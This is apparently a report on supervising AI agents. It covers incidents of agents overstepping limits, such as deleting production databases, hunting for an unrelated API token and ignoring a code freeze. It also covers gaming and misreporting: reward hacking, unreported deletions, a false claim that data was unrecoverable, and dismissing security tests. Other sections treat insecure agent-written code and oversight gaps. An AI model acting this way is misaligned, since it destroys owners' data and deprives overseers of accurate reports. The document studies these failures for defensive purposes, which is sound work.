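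The same reasoning suggests a problem with training models on reviewers' ratings, although this is an argument by analogy and not an experimental result. In this kind of training, a person or a program rates the agent's work, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more common. Suppose the reviewers see the plan, the agent's summary and the result of the check, but not the rejected rows. An agent that repairs the bad dates passes the check 90% of the time, because repairs sometimes go wrong, while an agent that skips those rows passes 99% of the time. Skipping therefore earns the higher average rating, and training makes it more common, even if the agent has no wish to deceive anyone.

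Rewarding measured work can also improve unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus for measured work becomes more attractive when doing either kind of work makes the other easier. A coding agent that reads a program carefully is more likely to pass the tests and also more likely to avoid faults that the tests don't cover. Training on visible results probably improves a good deal of hidden work in this way. The danger is in details where care makes the visible result slower or less certain, as with the bad dates.

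A developer can't copy the fixed wage, because a model can't learn from ratings that never vary. Showing reviewers more of the work would help. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat constraints as a substitute for incentives, and predict that employers will restrict workers most where performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than an office worker on a fixed wage, because the commission already directs the salesperson's attention to the job. By the same logic, a supervisor should give an agent the least freedom in work whose quality the supervisor can't judge.

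### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), described a version of this for AI, which he called the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* sets it out formally. An overseer, B, values outcomes according to a function U. An agent, A, takes an action y, and B gives it a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of U(y). B wants the rewards to lead A to try its best to maximise U.

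This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict where the estimate is too high or too low. As far as A can tell, the action with the highest expected reward then also has the highest expected value. But suppose repairing the retailer's dates has a value of 10 and skipping the rows has a value of 4. The overseer sees only a finished copy and a passed check, and gives 9 for skipping the rows and 8 for the repair, which took longer. The agent has read the error messages, so it has the information to predict that the 9 is too high. If its training favours high rewards, it will skip the rows.

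Arbital stresses that the difficulty remains even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. An art critic may know far more than a painter and still praise a copy as original because the critic has never seen the picture the painter copied. The critic lacks a piece of information that greater intelligence may not supply. The same applies when a company uses a stronger model to review a weaker one's work. The stronger model needs the rejected rows and the error messages, which a summary of the migration may omit.

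### Whether better models infer unstated requirements

Some people expect many of these failures to fade as models improve, because a good enough model, like a good employee, shouldn't need to be told to keep every customer's record. Passi and Singh agree that better agents will fail less often, but they expect some failures to remain.

Some evidence suggests that models can work out what people leave unsaid. *AURA* (2026) tested an agent on 100 questions with a hidden purpose. For example, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether the colleague is free. On a scale from 0 to 1 for meeting the hidden need, literal answers scored 0.22. An agent that could look up further information scored 0.73, and one that also had to infer the person's intent scored 0.80.

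Most of the improvement came without the explicit inference step. In a comparison where the model had no examples, the benefit of that step fell to 0.035, which could easily be chance. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, so current models may well need less help, but a wrong action does more harm than an incomplete answer to a question.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents' actions in 205 scenarios where a simple request came with an unstated requirement, such as respecting a privacy boundary or avoiding a catastrophic mistake. The agent could discover each requirement by exploring its simulated surroundings. Of 16 models, the best passed 48.3% of the scenarios. That result is from February 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so it is a poor guide to how the best agents perform now.

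More recent evidence still supports writing requirements down. *AM-Bench* (October 2026) found that agents complied less well when a task's constraints were unclear, and that they seldom asked for clarification. It advises users to specify which data an agent may read, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. Permission to read a report, for instance, should be separate from permission to open the records behind it. This advice is based on the results, but the benchmark did not test whether following it helps.

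It would also help if agents admitted to skipping steps, since a reviewer could then deal with the omissions. *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, by a creator of that benchmark, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, reports that models usually say when they skip a procedure or use a fallback answer. These comments often revealed the most obvious departures from the instructions, but the writer still missed plenty of other errors when reviewing the work. An agent can disclose only the faults it has noticed, so an honest report may still be wrong.

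A supervisor could test the optimistic view by giving a current agent the same tasks in two versions, one that states a requirement and one that omits it. The tasks should come from the supervisor's own work, and the score should depend on what the agent did to the systems, not on what it reported. If the agent meets the requirement nearly every time, and equally often in both versions, it is inferring what people leave out.

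In some of the tasks, ignoring the requirement should be the quicker way to finish. In others, the agent should be unable to discover the requirement on its own, so that the right response is to ask. A few should have no hidden requirement, because otherwise an agent that invents restrictions or asks about everything would do well.

The pass rate has to be very high, because small error rates compound over open choices as they do over the steps of a plan. An agent that got each of the retailer's twenty choices right 99% of the time would get all twenty right in only 82% of migrations. Some wrong choices would be harmless, so fewer than 18% of migrations would cause damage. Even an agent that passed every test could go wrong if the supervisor gave it an outdated copy of the customer table to check its work against.

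## Finding faults in agent-written code that passes its tests

Programmers check an agent's code much as they check each other's, by running tests. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are quick and don't require anyone to read the code, so a supervisor who approved a plan may see little besides the test results before accepting the work. But a test covers only the behaviour that someone thought to specify, and much of security consists of things a program should refuse to do.

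### A patch that left the hole open

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a command-injection flaw. The program built a command from outside text and passed it to the shell, which runs typed commands. Such a flaw lets an attacker run a second command by typing it after a file name and a semicolon. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but it kept the call to the shell. A harmful command can be very short, so the limit did little. The tests used only harmless inputs, and the patch passed them all.

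Passing a test is evidence against a fault only if code with the fault is more likely to fail that test. Suppose an agent writes 100 such patches, of which 60 close the hole and 40 leave it open. If the test uses an ordinary file name, 95% of each kind pass, because the hole makes no difference to ordinary input. That leaves 57 good patches and 38 bad ones, so the bad share is still 40%. Now suppose a second test uses a malicious file name, and 95% of the remaining bad patches fail it while all the good ones pass. About two bad patches remain alongside the 57 good ones, or roughly 3%.

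### Four levels of checking

Bai and colleagues gave 150 Python tasks to each of seven agent frameworks, software packages that turn one or more language models into a coding agent. Of the 1,050 runs, 20 produced no usable output. The researchers checked the code from the other 1,030 at four levels.

| Level | What it asks | Method | Command-injection patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Is this valid code? | Check the syntax | Passes |
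| L1 | Does it do its job? | Check the structure and run the available tests | Passes |
| L2 | Does it contain a known dangerous pattern? | Scan the text of the code with a tool called Bandit | Fails |
| L3 | How easily could an attacker exploit it? | Calculate a risk score | Fails |

The L3 score adds points for outside inputs and dangerous operations and subtracts points for safeguards. Suppose the command-injection program gets its input from a web request, which adds 4 points. Running a command adds 10, multiplied by 1.5 because outside input is present and by 1.3 because the task was about this weakness. The remaining original flaw adds another 10, and the length check might subtract 2. The total is 4 + 10 × 1.5 × 1.3 + 10 − 2 = 31.5, which is above the threshold of 15.

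This "exploitability assessment" only looks for patterns in the code and doesn't attack the running program, so it can raise false alarms. The two security levels flagged 252 runs that had passed L0 and L1. The researchers examined each by hand, dismissed 82 and confirmed 170 as silent failures, 22 of which they rated critical.

### Omission, introduction and inadequacy

The researchers sorted the 170 cases by what the agent had done wrong.

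| Type | Cases | What happened | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | The agent left out a security measure that the task needed | Calls to existing functions |
| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | The agent added a vulnerability that was not there before | Configuration files |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | The agent added a defence that an attacker can get around | Code that handles input |

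The command-injection patch is an omission. In 42 of the 82 omissions, the agent likewise kept a dangerous function that was already in the code, often after making cosmetic changes around it. In others, the existing code contained no trace of the missing control, so the agent would have had to infer the need for it from the purpose of the task.

Inadequate defences had the highest average risk score, 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introductions. One agent tried to confine users to a single folder by comparing file paths as plain text. Such a check might accept any path that begins with "/data/shop", which would also let users into "/data/shop-private". An inadequate defence can be worse than none, because a reviewer who sees it may assume the problem is fixed.

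New vulnerabilities made up 36% of the silent failures in frameworks that divide the work among several agents, compared with 20% in single-agent frameworks. The multi-agent frameworks produced files that nobody had requested, such as build scripts and settings, and some of the new vulnerabilities were in those files. A reviewer who reads only the file named in the request would miss them.

The 170 cases are 16.5% of the runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often agents fail silently, because the researchers chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular patterns and ran every framework on the outdated GPT-4o-mini. The categories apply to current models better than the rates do, since any agent that repairs code can leave out a defence, build a weak one or introduce a new vulnerability.

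### Reviewer agents that checked the work against the plan

Most of the multi-agent cases included an AI reviewer, but the reviewers rarely flagged the flaw before the final output. In one task, a planner agent divided a request into reading a file and formatting the response, but did not mention that users should reach only the files in one folder. An engineer agent wrote code that followed the plan, and the reviewer agent confirmed that the code was functionally complete and approved it. The reviewer missed the requirement because the text it worked from left it out, and a person who approves a plan can miss a requirement for the same reason.

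These cases show that giving an agent the title of reviewer does not guarantee a security review. They cannot show how good AI reviewers are in general, because the 170 runs exclude any in which a reviewer caught the flaw and the engineer fixed it.

Switching frameworks would not have helped much either. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness, and these repeated weaknesses accounted for 107 of the 170 cases. Bai and colleagues cannot tell whether the shared model, the prompts or the tasks caused the repetition. Recurring faults are, however, easier for a supervisor to find by sampling.

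### Results from stronger coding agents

Newer agents write working code far more reliably, but tests of that code's security are still discouraging. For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced vulnerabilities in open-source software to the change in which a human programmer had introduced them. They then gave agents the same job in the same version of the program. The benchmark has 105 tasks in C and C++, where a program that miscalculates the size of a piece of data can read or overwrite memory it should not touch.

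The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct code in 46.7% of tasks and code that was both correct and secure in 23.8%. So about half of its correct solutions had a security problem or at least triggered a scanner warning.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is larger and more recent, and covers seven programming languages and many more kinds of weakness. It turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks by asking agents to write a single function, a whole file or a large part of a program. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked in 89.1% of tasks and was also secure in 24.7% of tasks,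 so 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

Agents should do better than this on ordinary code, because both benchmarks consist of places where human programmers had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones. The figures measure how agents handle a trap when a task contains one, so a supervisor can't use them to estimate how many traps an ordinary task contains.

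One of the failures in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* shows how convincing vulnerable code can look. The model Kimi-K3 had to write a service that imports archives of YAML files (YAML is a text format for data). It read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines of code, and wrote 33 checks to test whether the import worked, fixing a bug that they revealed. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used a standard loading function that lets an uploaded file specify what kinds of object the program creates, which an attacker can exploit. Two other models used the safe version of the function.

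The share of attempts that produced working, secure code varied widely with the type of weakness. Across the six models, it was 34.3% for memory-safety tasks, 2.4% for tasks where the program had to refuse requests to forbidden network addresses, and 0.7% for tasks where it had to withhold information. Wu and colleagues suggest that a careful programmer routinely checks the size of data, but nothing in the code indicates who may see a customer's address. The agent would have to think about how people will use and attack the finished program.

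### Copying flaws from nearby code

Agents read the code around their task and imitate it, which usually helps the new code fit in. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also imitate that code's security flaws. In each comparison, the researchers kept the task the same and changed only the security of other code in the project.

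The first experiment had 96 tasks in which an agent wrote a new backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The project already held up to five other backends that the new one did not need. Each agent worked with secure existing backends, with insecure ones and with none. The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The agent filled in a missing piece of code, and similar code elsewhere in the project either had the relevant safety checks or lacked them.

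| Comparison | Average difference in secure, working code | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Backends: insecure neighbours against no neighbours | 3.4 points lower | 2.1 to 4.5 |
| Backends: secure neighbours against no neighbours | 4.4 points higher | 1.4 to 9.0 |
| Backends: secure against insecure neighbours | 7.8 points higher | Up to 12.5 |
| C and C++: secure against insecure similar code | 35.4 points higher | 25.0 to 49.0 |

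The 3.4 points measure only the harm from insecure neighbours, while the 7.8 points also include the benefit of secure ones. The C and C++ tasks have no such baseline, because the agent could not do the work without the rest of the project.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most affected. In the C and C++ tasks, 91% of its attempts were secure when the similar code was secure, and 42% when it was not. In one task, it read a nearby file with similar logic and included a check on the size of the data only when that file had one. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also wrote less secure code in the insecure projects.

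The gap is probably wider in the C and C++ tasks because the agent has to study the surrounding code to complete them. The choice of tasks also affects the size of the gap. The researchers looked for vulnerabilities with similar code elsewhere in the project, and where most of that code was secure, they removed the checks to create the insecure version. A supervisor should therefore expect an effect this large where a project repeats an insecure pattern close to the new work, and a much smaller one elsewhere. When the neighbouring backends had kinds of flaws that could not occur in the new one, the effect was small and inconsistent.

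Copying could make a project less secure over time, because each flawed addition gives the next agent another example to follow. This is a prediction, since Sun and colleagues studied only single additions. However, more insecure neighbours caused a larger decline in their backend experiment.

### What a better prompt can do

Secure code is clearly worth asking for, even though most attempts remain insecure. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its code worked almost as often as before. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. The added sentence did almost nothing to make code withhold information or refuse forbidden addresses when it should, probably because a general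 request for security does not specify the policy.

Sun and colleagues found similar results for copied flaws. With a general reminder about security, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% in the secure C and C++ projects but only 68% in the insecure ones. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code also narrowed the gap. With either instruction, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained across the five models.

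By contrast, an instruction to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Many teams routinely give this instruction, for good reasons. In the backend tasks, the warning against copying bugs also made agents copy fewer of the good patterns. It is more reliable to repair the insecure code before asking an agent to work beside it, so that the agent has good code to copy.

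### A second look by the same model

When an agent had written vulnerable C or C++ code, Sun and colleagues continued the conversation and asked it to review its work for bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases, with GPT-6 Astra the best at 75.8%. They often had the knowledge to see the problem but did not use it while writing. In their original reports, the models had warned of the flaw in at most 11.8% of cases, and three of the five never did. When asked in a separate branch why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases.

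A second review therefore takes little effort and is useful, as long as somebody asks for it. The 69.9% detection rate is the chance that a reviewer who inspects a faulty detail notices the fault. If 40 of 100 pieces of code contained such a flaw, a review at that rate would find about 28 and miss about 12.

The figure covers only code the researchers knew to be vulnerable, so the experiment gives no rate of false alarms. They also did not test whether the agents could repair the flaws they found. All the flaws concerned memory safety, which agents handle better than other kinds. An agent that wrote code without considering who may see a customer's address could well overlook the same point when rereading it.

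The result seems to conflict with the failure of the AI reviewers in the older frameworks. Those frameworks used much weaker models, but they also asked a different question: the reviewer in the file-reading task checked whether the work was complete, while Sun and colleagues asked directly about bugs. Neither study separates the effects of these two differences. Asking a reviewer specifically about security takes little effort, so a supervisor can do it before knowing which explanation is right.

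A different model may catch faults that the first one would miss. Wu and colleagues tested six models on 450 tasks. The best single model produced secure, working code in 113 of them, and at least one of the six did so in 198. No model succeeded on the other 252. These results measure how models write code, so they only suggest that models would also complement each other as reviewers.

Whichever model does the review, its findings should go to someone other than the agent that wrote the code. Wu and colleagues found that when Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, the model sometimes dismissed the test as too strict and left the problem unfixed.

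### Agents that cheat on the check

In most of these cases the agent appeared to be doing the job it was given. An agent can also pass a check in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

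*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

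GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Small differences between models are weak evidence, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be chance, and a supervisor can use it when choosing a model. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

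A model that rarely cheats may still produce many silent failures. The agent that left the command-injection hole open did not tamper with anything, and its patch would probably not count as cheating under Gray Swan's definition. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of one of the models that rarely cheat, wrote vulnerable or broken code in three quarters of Wu and colleagues' tasks.

The instructions and the surrounding work may also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents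 that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. As with insecure code, agents treat what they find as an example to follow. A team that catches a cheat should therefore both reject it and remove it from any record that other agents read.

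### Matching the check to the fault

No single check finds all of these faults, but each type has one that suits it.

| Fault | Check that can expose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of a known safeguard | A scanner with a list of dangerous functions, then an attack on the running program | Enter a file name that contains a second command |
| Omission of an unwritten policy | A test that the program refuses something | Log in as one customer and request another's record |
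| Inadequate defence | Attacks that use known ways around that kind of defence | Request a file from a folder with a similar name |
| Introduced vulnerability | A scan of every file the agent created or changed | Search the settings and test files for passwords |
| Copied flaw | A search for similar code, with the same attack on each match | Repeat the attack on the page the agent used as a model |
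| Cheating | Hidden tests on a clean copy, and a comparison of the files before and after | Look for changes to the tests themselves |

Scanners take the least effort of these because they analyze the code without running it, but they raise many false alarms. When Chen and colleagues examined 120 pieces of agent-written code that their scanner had flagged, 11.4% were truly vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions and 49.6% were harmless. Reviewers have to read every warning in the limited time they have. Attacking the running program gives a much clearer answer because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists, although a failed attack doesn't rule it out.

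The second row of the table requires human judgment more than the others do. For the retailer's new customer database, somebody has to decide which employees may see addresses, whether customers can download their own records and what happens to those records when an account closes. Once someone has written the policy down, an agent can quickly turn it into tests. But the results for withholding information suggest that agents rarely supply one themselves.

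An agent can cheat by altering the tests, so they have to be out of its reach. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* ran its hidden tests in a fresh environment, into which it copied only the files the agent was allowed to edit. Searching the logs can find other kinds of cheating. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at the US standards agency NIST, built an AI tool to search the logs of past evaluations. People then confirmed each case the tool reported, though it may have missed others.

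A supervisor can also test whether an agent cheats by planting a shortcut in a task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes tasks of this kind, in which software can detect when an agent uses the shortcut, so nobody has to judge whether it cheated. A company could plant similar shortcuts in a few test tasks before it trusts a new model with real ones.

Security tests also need to be checked. Wu and colleagues' experts found that many of the existing tests they had planned to use searched the text of the code, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comments, which have no effect when the program runs. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program and accepted a security test only if it failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the repaired one. They also pasted the correct repair into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the security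 tests still failed.

Security tests have to run together with functional ones, because a program that does nothing at all will resist every attack.

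## Preventing destructive commands on the way to an approved result

A team can test an agent's code and reject it before anyone uses it, but a command that an agent runs on a live system takes effect immediately, so a later check can't prevent a deletion. Since 2025, several people have lost databases or files because an agent doing ordinary work for them deleted things they hadn't asked it to delete.

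### Deletions that served no part of the task

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. It lost production data on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He describes an agent running in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate version of the system for testing.

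1. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that a login did not work as expected.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.
3. It searched for a credential that would let it do so, and found an API token, which is a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single instruction, volumeDelete, with the volume's identification number.
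5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database (the live one that customers use). Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

The credential was a Railway API token, according to both Crane and Railway. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly calls it an AWS key. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it gave access to everything in the customer's account, according to Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026).

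Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including project tokens, which are limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have helped. Project tokens don't limit what a program can do within their environment, so one made for changing production web addresses might still have been able to delete the production volume.

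Crane believed the recent backups were gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume, and restored a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent that Saturday helping the firms rebuild them from payment records and emails. Abdelwahab says the backups only appeared unavailable, and that Railway also kept separate disaster backups offsite. PocketOS got its data back two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

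Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but it immediately erased volumes deleted through its API, the interface that programs use. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window did not cover API deletions. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to the API.

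Railway confirms the token, the instruction and the recovery. The credential mismatch and the agent's written explanation come from Crane's report. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the other facts, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

The best-known earlier case involved Replit, whose agent builds apps for people who may not program. In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was nine days into building an app with the agent. SaaStr's founder, Lemkin, had ordered a code freeze, a temporary ban on changes to the program, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. Testing and live use shared one database, so the commands deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

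The agent then said that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollback, so it may not have known. Either way, the owner of a damaged system should check the recovery options rather than rely on the agent's word. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming that the agent deleted production data. The numbers of warnings and records come from SaaStr.

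### Ordinary operations aimed at the wrong target

In other cases the agent chose a normal operation but applied it to something valuable. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records one such case from 28 July 2026, and Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) describes it in more detail. A developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. The developer connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure.

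The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with a program's code. It ran "prisma migrate diff", which compares two versions of that structure. The name doesn't suggest a deletion, but to make the comparison Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds by replaying every recorded change. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, Madden (2026) explains that the tool usually creates the shadow database itself. Hosting companies often forbid this, and the user then has to supply an address for it.

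The agent supplied the address of the live database, and Prisma emptied it without asking for confirmation, as it would empty any shadow database. The reset affected all 22 tables, whose data included nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison settings, the user accounts and the reviews. Two tables disappeared completely because the recorded changes were out of date and didn't include them.

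The agent noticed within minutes, stopped and told the developer. Backups and other sources supplied most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site. This account comes from the developer's Reddit post. Madden's article mentions the case and independently confirms that the command behaves this way.

The September 2026 case has the weakest evidence, a single Reddit post that its writer later deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which summarises TechRadar's story, the agent was repairing a program that analysed old stock-options data, and it did most of the work correctly. Part of the job was to rebuild a test environment whose folders contained Windows junctions.

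A junction is a Windows pointer that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another. Suppose C:\test\prices is a junction to C:\live\prices. Someone who deletes the test folder normally wants to remove the pointer and keep the live prices. If the deletion treats the junction as a real folder, it follows the pointer and erases the live files. The agent's deletion did this and also irreparably damaged the project's Git repository, which stored earlier versions. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

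OpenAI has described a similar mistake in its own agent. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, mostly when the agent had full access, no sandbox and no Auto-review. The agent tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, but deleted the personal folder by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports much the same error in a different company's model.

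### An obstacle, a quick fix and too much access

In these incidents, the agent meets an obstacle and chooses a fix that would be reasonable in a test environment, where deleting something and rebuilding it is often the quickest solution. But the agent's permissions let the fix reach live data, and no one can undo it immediately. The table shows how the four main cases fit this pattern and gives one control that would have stopped each.

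| Case | Obstacle | The agent's fix | What let it reach live data | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A login that did not work | Delete a volume it took to be part of staging | A token for the whole account, in a readable file | Keep production tokens where the agent cannot read them |
| Personal website | Prisma probably needed a shadow database | Supply the database address it had | A login that could erase the live database | Give the agent a copy of the database to work on |
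| Stock-options program | An old test environment to replace | Delete its folders | Permission to delete files outside those folders | A sandbox that checks where each file is really stored |
| Replit | Empty query results | Run commands that altered the database | One database for testing and live use | Separate databases |

The pattern fits PocketOS best. The stock-options agent hardly faced an obstacle, since its job included clearing away the old environment, and it did that badly. Replit's agent had been explicitly told to change nothing, so its fix was unreasonable even locally. But all four agents had access to live data that their work did not require, and a supervisor can remove such access without predicting which obstacle will come up.

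Instructions did not stop the deletions. PocketOS's agent had a written rule against destructive commands unless the user requested them, and Lemkin had warned his agent eleven times. Madden argues that a tool's own warnings are no better, because an agent tries to get its command to finish and the error message often includes the option that skips the warning. Madden cites a case in which an agent asked to handle a single database field dropped 87 tables.

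Madden is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database and no command for resetting a database. It also records which version of the structure each database has, and will not run changes planned for a different version. These measures should prevent the July mistake. However, Madden concedes that no such tool can stop an agent that has the database's login from connecting directly and running any command. The supervisor therefore has to limit the login as well as the tool.

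A list of forbidden words that included "delete" would have blocked volumeDelete but allowed "migrate diff". The damage in July came from the address in the command. Software can compare that address with a list of live systems and refuse to run the command if it matches.

### Why review afterwards comes too late

Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion within ten minutes, and the July agent reported its own mistake. Nobody needed better detection in either case, because everyone involved could see that the data was gone.

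Watching the agent live may not be much better. The September agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second, so a person who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost nearly 4,700. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a single instruction, so no one could have interrupted it partway.

A person who inspects a command before it runs could prevent the loss only by recognising what the command will do. The PocketOS instruction identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers that didn't show it was the production volume. The July command looked like a comparison. A command that deletes C:\test looks safe to anyone who doesn't know about the junction inside it.

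*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and files, similarly found that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call will do to files. Deletions made up 39% of the reports, and writes that overwrote or otherwise damaged files made up 44%. Among the reports that showed whether the owner could recover the files, 23% described a total loss and another 17% a partial loss.

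Recovery can matter more than how often an agent makes mistakes. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested live agents on nine database systems and then tried to restore what they had lost. ClickHouse had the highest loss of the nine before recovery, but afterwards it and Cassandra had the lowest permanent loss. In one set of 83 replayed runs, 33 still had a permanent loss. Agents also destroyed backups in some runs, so a backup that the agent can delete offers little protection.

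Reading old logs can still help with the next run. If an agent searched unrelated files for a token and the one it found didn't work, no harm was done, but the log shows the supervisor that the agent looks for credentials it wasn't given. The supervisor can then remove any other credentials before the agent finds one that works.

### Incidents without a denominator

None of these reports shows how often agents destroy data, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing goes wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera, which sells data-security products, chose these cases because damage occurred. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if they came from a million runs, and one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

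The number of incidents is also uncertain. Companies have good reason to keep them quiet, and a single loss can produce several reports, as the July case did. Dramatic losses probably attract the most coverage, and the deletion of an unimportant folder would be unlikely to make the news. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from October 2026, is a likely example of a loss reported because it was dramatic.

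A few studies do count more than the disasters, though none gives a rate for ordinary use.

| Study | What it counted | What it found | Why it is not a general rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents for Everyone* | 5,816 tool calls in a workshop | 57 cases of tool misuse, no unauthorised changes to live data | Short exercises, with an instruction to use a test server |
| *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* | 118 agent failures in one project | 6 destructive or risky actions (5.1%) | It divides by failures and leaves out successful runs |
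| *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* | 9,468 test runs | Permanent losses on some systems | The researchers built the tasks to study damage |

The workshop comes closest to a record of normal work. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) notes that most of its tool errors were failed requests that the agent then corrected. The workshop saw no unauthorised changes in 5,816 calls, but a record of this size cannot rule out a rare disaster. If every call had the same independent chance p of making an unauthorised change, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^5816, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about one in 1,900. A company whose agents made 10,000 calls a week could therefore have about five unauthorised changes a week without contradicting the workshop's result. The true figure is probably much lower, but the workshop can't establish that.

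The six destructive or risky actions in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) made up 5.1% of failures, which is easy to misread as 5.1% of runs. They would be 0.06% of runs if the project's agents had completed 10,000, and 0.6% if they had completed 1,000.

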